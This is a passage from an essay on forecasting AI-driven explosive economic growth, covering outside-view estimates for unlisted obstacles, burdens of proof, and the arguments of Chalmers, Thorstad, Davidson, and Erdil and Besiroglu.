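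A list of obstacles without numbers will therefore tend to increase doubt, while the same list with a small probability beside each item may reduce it. Neither impression is a substitute for adding up the probabilities. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which here means describing workarounds as fully as obstacles. Asking a plain two-way question is also a useful check. When the researchers asked medical students whether the heart patient would survive his hospital stay or die, the average estimates were 78 percent for survival and 21 percent for death, which add up to almost 100.

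### The price of what nobody has named

An estimate also needs to include the probability of obstacles that nobody has listed yet. Forecasters can estimate this probability by looking at how similar projects turned out, an approach that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and Kahneman later called the outside view. Thinking harder about the project itself is a poor way to estimate it, because people can't examine obstacles they haven't thought of.

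Daniel Kahneman learned the value of checking how similar projects had turned out while writing a school textbook with a team in Israel. The team expected to finish in about two years. Then one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years. Nobody could have predicted the particular illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic problems that delayed it, but the record of other teams already reflected troubles like these.

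Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected the best-known records of this kind. In 2002 he and his colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Since 2004, British transport planners have used such data to correct their budgets without having to say what will go wrong. A planner adds 40 percent to a railway's initial estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 percent for an 80 percent chance.

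A forecaster can use the same approach for probabilities. Suppose 40 percent of comparable projects succeeded on time, and analysis of the listed obstacles gives a 60 percent chance of getting past all of them. The chance that no unlisted obstacle then prevents success on time must be 40/60, or 67 percent, so the chance that one does is 33 percent. Using the full 60 percent failure rate for unlisted obstacles would count the listed ones twice, because they contributed to failures in the comparison group too.

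#### The choice of comparison

It is hard to decide which projects are comparable. In Flyvbjerg's later data, the average cost overrun was about 1 percent for solar farms, 73 percent for information technology projects and 120 percent for nuclear power stations. AI-driven growth could depend on all three, so somebody who wants a large or small remainder can get it by choosing which one to use as the comparison.

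About 18 percent of the information technology projects had overruns above 50 percent, and the average overrun among those projects was about 450 percent. For projects like these, a forecaster should use the whole distribution rather than only the average, since a heavy tail can also make the longest delay much longer.

Forecasters can benefit from dividing a forecast into parts that have good records. Power plants, chip factories and clinical trials have long histories, so each can have its own remainder. The claim that AI will transform the whole economy has far fewer precedents, and people disagree about which ones count. A forecaster should choose several comparison groups before looking at their results, and then report the range. If the answer varies from 10 to 60 percent depending on the group, that range describes the state of knowledge more accurately than a single figure in the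 middle.

The forecasts in the comparison group also have to come from people with incentives similar to the forecaster's. Flyvbjerg attributes many overruns to promoters who deliberately understated costs to win approval. AI companies raising money may have the same motive, so a correction based on his data makes sense for their plans. It makes less sense for Cowen's forecast of an extra half point of growth, because he wasn't trying to get a project approved and already allows for unnamed bottlenecks.

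Comparable forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's projection of the electricity available to AI was too low, probably by more than half. If a forecaster counts only projects that ran late, the remainder will account for unexpected obstacles but not for unexpected help.

### When a new obstacle should change the estimate

The same calculation gives a rule for obstacles that people add later. Let N be the chance of getting past all the named obstacles, and U the chance that nothing unnamed then gets in the way. The overall estimate is:

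S = N × U

In the example, N is 60 percent, U is 67 percent and S is 40 percent. Suppose a sceptic names a new obstacle, such as a transformer shortage, that everybody agrees has a 15 percent chance of stopping the project. If comparable projects also ran into parts shortages, U already covers this risk, and naming it moves it from the remainder to the list. N then falls to 51 percent, U rises to 78 percent, and S stays at 40 percent.

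An obstacle with no counterpart in the comparison group is different. Davidson's worry about replacing human data with something better might be an example, since no railway or power station ever had that problem. If the remainder didn't cover it at all, S falls to 0.40 × 0.85, or 34 percent. More generally, if q is the chance that the new obstacle stops the project and c is the share of that risk that the remainder already covered:

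New estimate = S × (1 − (1 − c) × q)

If c is 80 percent, the estimate falls only from 40 to 39 percent. People will disagree about c, but that is a narrower dispute than whether the obstacle matters, and they can partly settle it by checking what delayed earlier projects.

The remainder can't absorb new obstacles indefinitely. If a single new obstacle had a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, U could be at most 50 percent, so S would fall to 30 percent or less. A series of smaller obstacles has the same effect. The next table compares two forecasters who start with the same list, but only one of them sets aside a remainder. Each new obstacle is independent and has a 15 percent chance of stopping the project.

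| New obstacles | Estimate without a remainder | Estimate with a 33% remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 51% | 40% |
| 2 | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 37% | 37% at most |

A forecaster without a remainder has to lower the forecast each time somebody thinks of a new problem. A forecaster with one can ignore the first two new problems but not the third, because by then the remainder is used up. If serious obstacles keep appearing faster than the remainder allowed for, it was too small from the start, and the forecaster should make it larger.

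The same rule applies when optimists name a workaround. People found ways around many obstacles in comparable projects too, so the record already reflects ordinary ingenuity. Replacing a late gas turbine with solar panels and batteries is an ordinary workaround, so naming it should hardly raise the estimate. AI that found and tested workarounds far faster than people can would justify a larger increase, because none of the comparable projects had such help.

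## Who has to prove what

A sceptic and an optimist can agree on how to add up obstacles and still disagree about one of them because the evidence is inconclusive. Each may then say the other has to prove their case. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Courts divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence to make a question worth considering, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury. The two duties can fall on different sides. In England and most American states, a person accused of murder who claims self-defence must point to some evidence of it, such as a witness who saw the victim attack first. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not self-defence.

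This arrangement keeps court trials from going on indefinitely, because the prosecution has to disprove only the defences that have some evidence behind them, not every defence a lawyer could imagine. By the same rule, an optimist could ignore the bare suggestion that something will hold AI back, but would have to answer a sceptic who showed that clinical trials take more than six years.

### Living with open lists

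The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in 1949 that many legal claims hold only until somebody raises a good defence, and he called such claims defeasible. If one person makes an offer and another accepts it, they normally have a contract, but fraud, threats or an illegal purpose can undo it. Hart argued that any accurate definition of a valid contract needs the word "unless", followed by a list of defences that is never quite complete.

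Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to make machines plan. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called it the qualification problem. Nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. For example, turning the key starts a car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty or the exhaust pipe is blocked.

In a 1980 article, McCarthy imagined giving someone a puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a small boat. The solver first acts like an optimist and invents workarounds, suggesting a bridge upstream and then a helicopter, because the puzzle doesn't exclude them. When he hears the intended solution, he acts like a sceptic and invents obstacles, objecting that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

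McCarthy's solution was to assume that the only obstacles and the only ways across the river are those that follow from the known facts. A program using this rule plans to use the boat, and drops the plan if a leak is added to the facts. The courts Hart describes similarly treat a contract as valid until someone shows fraud.

Both methods start from a default and work because exceptions are rare. Most contracts are valid and most boats float. Nobody has seen an economy in which AI can do nearly all the work, so we can't draw a default from experience in the same way. A sceptic can start from growth of 2 percent a year and ask for evidence of a change, while an optimist can start from the growth models, in which abundant AI workers make growth explode, and ask for evidence of an obstacle. Hart and McCarthy explain how to reason from an agreed default, but not which one to choose.

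### Chalmers and the missing defeaters

*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, sets out the optimists' case. It argues that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and AI far beyond human intelligence within decades more. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of motivation or a ban. He avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, are not a defeater. If each gain in intelligence produces a smaller gain in the next generation, one of his premises may be false.

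Bottlenecks are hard to classify in this scheme. Chalmers admits in a footnote that resource limitations could count either as defeaters or as limits on AI systems' capacity to build better successors. If a chip shortage is a defeater, it stops superintelligent AI from arriving but leaves his argument intact. If it means that AI systems never had that capacity, the argument fails. He says the difference matters little for his purposes, which is fair for a philosophical argument, but a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a shortage either way.

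Chalmers holds that opponents must say where the argument fails, and that proponents must make the case that no obstacle or defeater will intervene. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he said he had wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise they reject. By his count, only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. When another commentator suggested that humanity might destroy itself first, Chalmers was content with the limited conclusion that a singularity will happen if nothing defeats it, which is compatible with a very low probability that it will happen.

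### Thorstad and extraordinary claims

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond the average person. He argues that they must give "many excellent reasons" for such a strong claim. It is not enough to show that the growth is physically possible, or that current evidence doesn't exclude it.

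Some people who take rapid growth seriously agree that showing it is possible does not establish how likely it is. In the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), the physicist Damon Binder argues that scarce raw materials are no hard barrier to a rapid expansion of industry. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an expansion is possible but provide very little evidence of its likelihood.

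Thorstad's demand does not automatically apply to explosive economic growth. He separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Anyone who quotes him against a forecast of 30 percent growth is therefore applying his argument to a claim he treats separately. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, also distinguishes weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argues that the objections to the weak version are much less compelling.

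He is also inconsistent about bottlenecks. In his example, nine tenths of an algorithm's component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, so the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. He first concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His argument supports only the weaker claim, because a constant handicap slows progress without ending the acceleration, and even a hard limit allows rapid growth until the economy or the algorithm comes close to it.

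### Erdil and Besiroglu and the missing numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu ask sceptics to quantify their objections, and use energy and land to show why this matters. Growth must end eventually because the Earth is finite, but the dispute is about whether it ends before becoming explosive. They calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow by 30 percent a year for 16 years before filling that space.

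This defeats the general argument that the planet is finite, but a sceptic could accept every figure and still object that power stations take years to build, however much sunlight there is. In discussing this kind of delay, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in single years, so explosive growth would need to be only twice as fast as the best years. That is a reasonable answer for one country catching up with richer ones, but a weaker one for the whole world, which would have no richer economy to copy or buy machines from.

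### Davidson's question: why now?

Davidson stated his rule during an exchange about a research note on robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how robots that build more robots could expand the physical economy at an accelerating rate. They guess that scarce resources won't prevent this, because shortages have never capped economic growth. People have instead used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or become better at mining.

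In the comments on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that scarce farmland held back growth for most of human history, and that the same reasoning would rule out every possible constraint, since output is still growing and nothing has ever capped it. Davidson replied that it may well be a fully general argument, but he thought that after such a long history of growth, it was up to the sceptic to explain why a bottleneck would start to matter during explosive growth and not before. He accepted that more raw materials would raise output, but argued that a growing economy can use some of its output to get more of them.

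The reader then asked how much evidence that history provides. World output has grown tenfold four to five times in 10,000 years. The reader said that, given this record, a resource bottleneck during the next tenfold increase would be surprising. A bottleneck at some point in the next three tenfold increases would be less likely than not, but not particularly surprising.

A simple formula gives similar answers. If an economy has come through k tenfold increases without trouble, the chance that it comes through d more is:

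k/(k + d)

With k at 4.5, the chance of trouble is 18 percent in the next tenfold increase and 40 percent in the next three.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives this formula for events over time, such as earthquakes. It assumes that events occur at a constant but unknown average rate, λ. Its starting assumption about λ gives the same answer whether people measure time in days or decades. It also adds one imaginary event, because a record with no events would otherwise give an absurd result. After k periods without an event, the probability density of λ is k × e^(−kλ). For any given λ, the chance of d more periods without an event is e^(−dλ), and averaging over all values of λ gives k/(k + d).

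Applying the formula to growth adds the assumption that each tenfold increase in output is equally dangerous, however long it takes. The result also depends on what counts as the record:

| Record | Tenfold increases so far | Trouble in the next one | Trouble in the next three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output over 10,000 years | 4.5 | 18% | 40% |
| Output since the Industrial Revolution | about 2.5 | 29% | 55% |
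| Output over 10,000 years, with scarce farmland as one past bottleneck | 4.5 | 33% | 64% |
| Growth rate since the start of farming | 1.5 | 40% | – |

The third row squares k/(k + d), following Sevilla and Erdil's version for a record with one event. The last row comes from Erdil and Besiroglu, who count tenfold increases in the growth rate instead of in output. Explosive growth needs only one more such increase. Erdil and Besiroglu treat 40 percent as a naive starting point and settle on a substantially lower figure after considering land, energy and capital.

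Growth in output is the better measure for land, minerals and energy, because a larger economy needs more of them. The growth rate is the better measure for limits on speed, such as the time it takes to build a power station. Neither record justifies assuming a constant risk of hitting a limit, because limits such as sunlight become more likely to bind as the economy approaches them, while better technology could make others less likely to. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when people have good reasons to expect a long wait and only a short record to go on.

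The reader's reply therefore weakens Davidson's argument more for the distant future than for the near future. At 30 percent growth a year, a tenfold increase takes almost nine years. For raw materials, at least, an 82 percent chance of getting through it is good news for anyone who expects a decade of explosive growth. Three tenfold increases would take 26 years, and a 40 percent chance of trouble over that period is too high to dismiss.

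Sceptics can also answer Davidson's question. One answer is that one constraint hid another, as when the battery laboratory's shortage of technicians became apparent only after the laboratory bought a second furnace. Another is that growth was too slow for the constraint to matter. At 2 percent a year, an economy takes 35 years to double, so a six-year clinical trial hardly affects total output. At 30 percent, it doubles every 2.6 years, so more than two doublings pass before the trial ends.

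His rule makes sense as a burden of production. A sceptic should offer some mechanism that explains the timing, which is easy for clinical trials. The rule would be too strict as a burden of persuasion, because optimists would win every case that the evidence left open. Sceptics could also use the record of steady 2 percent growth to ask optimists a similar question, and optimists would then need to offer a mechanism but not a proof.

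### What a burden adds to a probability

A forecaster who thinks the evidence is evenly balanced can report 50 percent instead of picking a side, so they don't need a rule about which side loses a tie.

In forecasting, a dispute over the burden of proof is usually a dispute over prior probability, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before seeing the evidence. Thorstad, for instance, defines an extraordinary claim in a footnote as one with a low prior probability. Suppose researchers find evidence that is 20 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A person who started at 1 percent should move to 17 percent, while a person who started at 20 percent should move to 83 percent. If they still disagree, they need to compare their reasons for starting where they did, because arguing about who has the burden of proof won't help.

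This also means Thorstad may be counting some of his reasons twice. He gives five reasons to doubt the singularity hypothesis: that it is extraordinary, diminishing returns, bottlenecks, physical limits, and the slow growth of intelligence relative to computing power. The first is a separate reason if the hypothesis seems extraordinary because nothing similar has ever happened, but not if it seems so because growth usually runs into limits like the other four.

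#### Decisions and the cost of error

Burdens of proof matter when people have to act, because one kind of mistake can be much worse than another. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10 in 11, or about 91 percent.

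The same reasoning gives different thresholds for different decisions about AI. Suppose a law requiring AI companies to report on their automated research would cost $100 million, and would prevent $10 billion of damage if an intelligence explosion happened. The law is worth its cost if the chance of an explosion is above 1 percent. Suppose also that a government is considering borrowing heavily because it expects explosive growth to repay the debt. If it would lose nine times as much from being wrong as it would gain from being right, it should borrow only if the chance is above 90 percent. A minister who puts the chance at 30 percent should support the reporting law and refuse to borrow.

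Chalmers applies this reasoning to research. If there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century, he thinks at least a hundred people should be working on the subject. Thorstad's low probability is compatible with this, as long as it isn't far below 1 percent.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for precautions. They consider five possible bottlenecks: diminishing returns, computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a fixed amount of time. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on how much fixed-time processes would limit progress. They conclude that the possibility of an intelligence explosion deserves serious attention because the stakes are so high.

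If people ignore probability, almost any precaution seems worthwhile against a large enough disaster. But some precautions are expensive or do serious harm themselves, for example by delaying useful medicines. Supporters of such a precaution need to give at least a rough probability of the disaster and an estimate of how much the precaution would reduce the damage, rather than just call the disaster "possible" or "uncertain".

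The burden of proof can also depend on who holds the evidence. In England, a driver accused of driving without a licence has to prove that he has one, because he can do so easily and the prosecution would struggle to prove that he doesn't. AI companies are in a similar position because only they know how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report this. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the idea has some support inside these companies. Until such rules exist, a company's silence is weak evidence for either side, since companies also keep secrets from competitors.

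### Rules for both sides

Five rules would put sceptics and optimists under the same obligations. Each has some basis in this debate, but nobody has proposed all five.

| Rule | What a sceptic should do | What an optimist should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a size and a date | Say how much an obstacle would reduce growth, and when | Say how fast growth would be, and by when | Erdil and Besiroglu ask sceptics for quantities; the rest is an extension |
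| Say what would show the claim false | Name a result that would prove the obstacle harmless | Name a result that would count as failure | Inferred from Chalmers's request that opponents name the premise they reject |
| Check the argument against known outcomes | Explain why the obstacle didn't stop earlier growth | Explain why earlier trends of the same kind ended | Davidson asks this of sceptics; the optimist's half is inferred from Thorstad |
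| Count each thing once | Combine obstacles that share a cause | Combine workarounds that share a cause | Erdil and Besiroglu warn about related objections; the rest is an extension |
| Hold workarounds to the same standard | Accept one that has good evidence behind it | Give its size, date and chance of success | Inferred from Thorstad's point that possibility is not enough |

#### Sizes and dates

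Erdil and Besiroglu give an example of a quantified objection. Suppose AI systems are so hard to control that people must keep doing a quarter of all tasks, and σ between tasks is one third. They consider it quite plausible that this would block explosive growth. By the formula for automated tasks, output could then rise at most eightfold. Growth would average 30 percent a year if that gain took eight years, and 11 percent if it took twenty. Whether the obstacle blocks explosive growth therefore also depends on how quickly the gain arrives.

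Demanding numbers can favour people who are willing to invent them. A sceptic may know that ambitious projects usually run late without being able to say which problem will delay this one. Kahneman's textbook-writing team couldn't have named its problem in advance either, but it could still have made a good forecast from the record of other teams. So a sceptic can reasonably give one figure for all obstacles together, as Cowen does with his half a percentage point, provided that any obstacles he lists are only examples.

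#### Results that would count against a claim

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from local measurements without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. The paper distinguishes growth that merely speeds up from growth that would, in theory, become infinite at a definite date. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and kept rising by ten points a month, it would be speeding up but would never become infinite. Slow growth at one stage can also be followed by more extreme growth later.

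So an optimist may be right that no single result next year would refute the theory. A forecast with a deadline can still fail, and MacAskill will lose his bet with Moll if growth stays ordinary through 2033. But governments can't wait that long to decide on precautions. A better question for shorter periods is how much a particular result would change someone's probability. An optimist could say, for example, that she would halve her estimate if AI companies' research were no faster in 2028 than in 2026, despite much better models.

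#### Known successes and known failures

Semiconductors show why sceptics should test their arguments on the past. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same pace because the industry spent vastly more on research. Someone who predicted a slowdown in 1971 only because ideas get harder to find would have been wrong. Thorstad argues that the future will differ because spending can't keep rising like that. The dispute is over whether AI could supply the extra research effort instead.

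Optimists have failed predictions to explain too. Thorstad also describes a 1960 model that extended the accelerating trend in world population until the population became infinite in 2026. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion. Anyone who extends an accelerating trend in AI should be able to explain why the same method failed for population and what makes AI different.

This rule depends heavily on which outcomes people choose. An economist who claimed that farmland limits income would have been right for most of the past 10,000 years but wrong for the past two centuries. A limit can also be new, and then its absence from the record proves little. The rule is better for rejecting overly general arguments, such as "something always gets in the way", than for judging specific claims about power stations or trials.

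#### Counting things once

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that several objections to explosive growth depend on the same number, σ. People might keep certain tasks because AI is unreliable, because robots perform poorly or because the law requires it. A high σ would weaken all of these objections, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them as independent.

However, combining obstacles can hide differences between them. A shortage of transformers and a county's refusal to grant planning permission both belong under "energy", but either can stop a data centre, and solving one would not solve the other. Two obstacles deserve separate entries if one could plausibly disappear while the other remained. Even then, a forecaster should allow for any cause they share.

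#### Workarounds

Chan and colleagues discuss training time, a bottleneck that could be a good test of how the two sides treat workarounds. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, so a sceptic might predict that no company will fully retrain its best model more than four times a year before 2030. If that prediction held and each new model brought as much progress as a year does now, AI could improve at most four times as fast as today.

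Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this limit. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training would let a system reach a given level of ability sooner. They add that it is unclear how far these approaches can go. An optimist relying on them would need to make a more specific claim, for instance that by 2028 at least three quarters of each year's progress will come from improvements made after the main training. AI companies could check that prediction with data they already have.

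A good reason to be more lenient towards workarounds is that nobody can describe an invention in detail before somebody makes it. Crookes, for example, could call for nitrogen from the air but could not have described Haber's method.

Optimists can handle this difficulty as sceptics handle unnamed obstacles, by looking at how often industries under similar pressure found a substitute in time. That record would let them count inventions that nobody can yet describe, but it would also limit the probability they could give those inventions. An optimist who expects AI to find substitutes faster than people did should say how much faster, and which part of the delay AI would remove.
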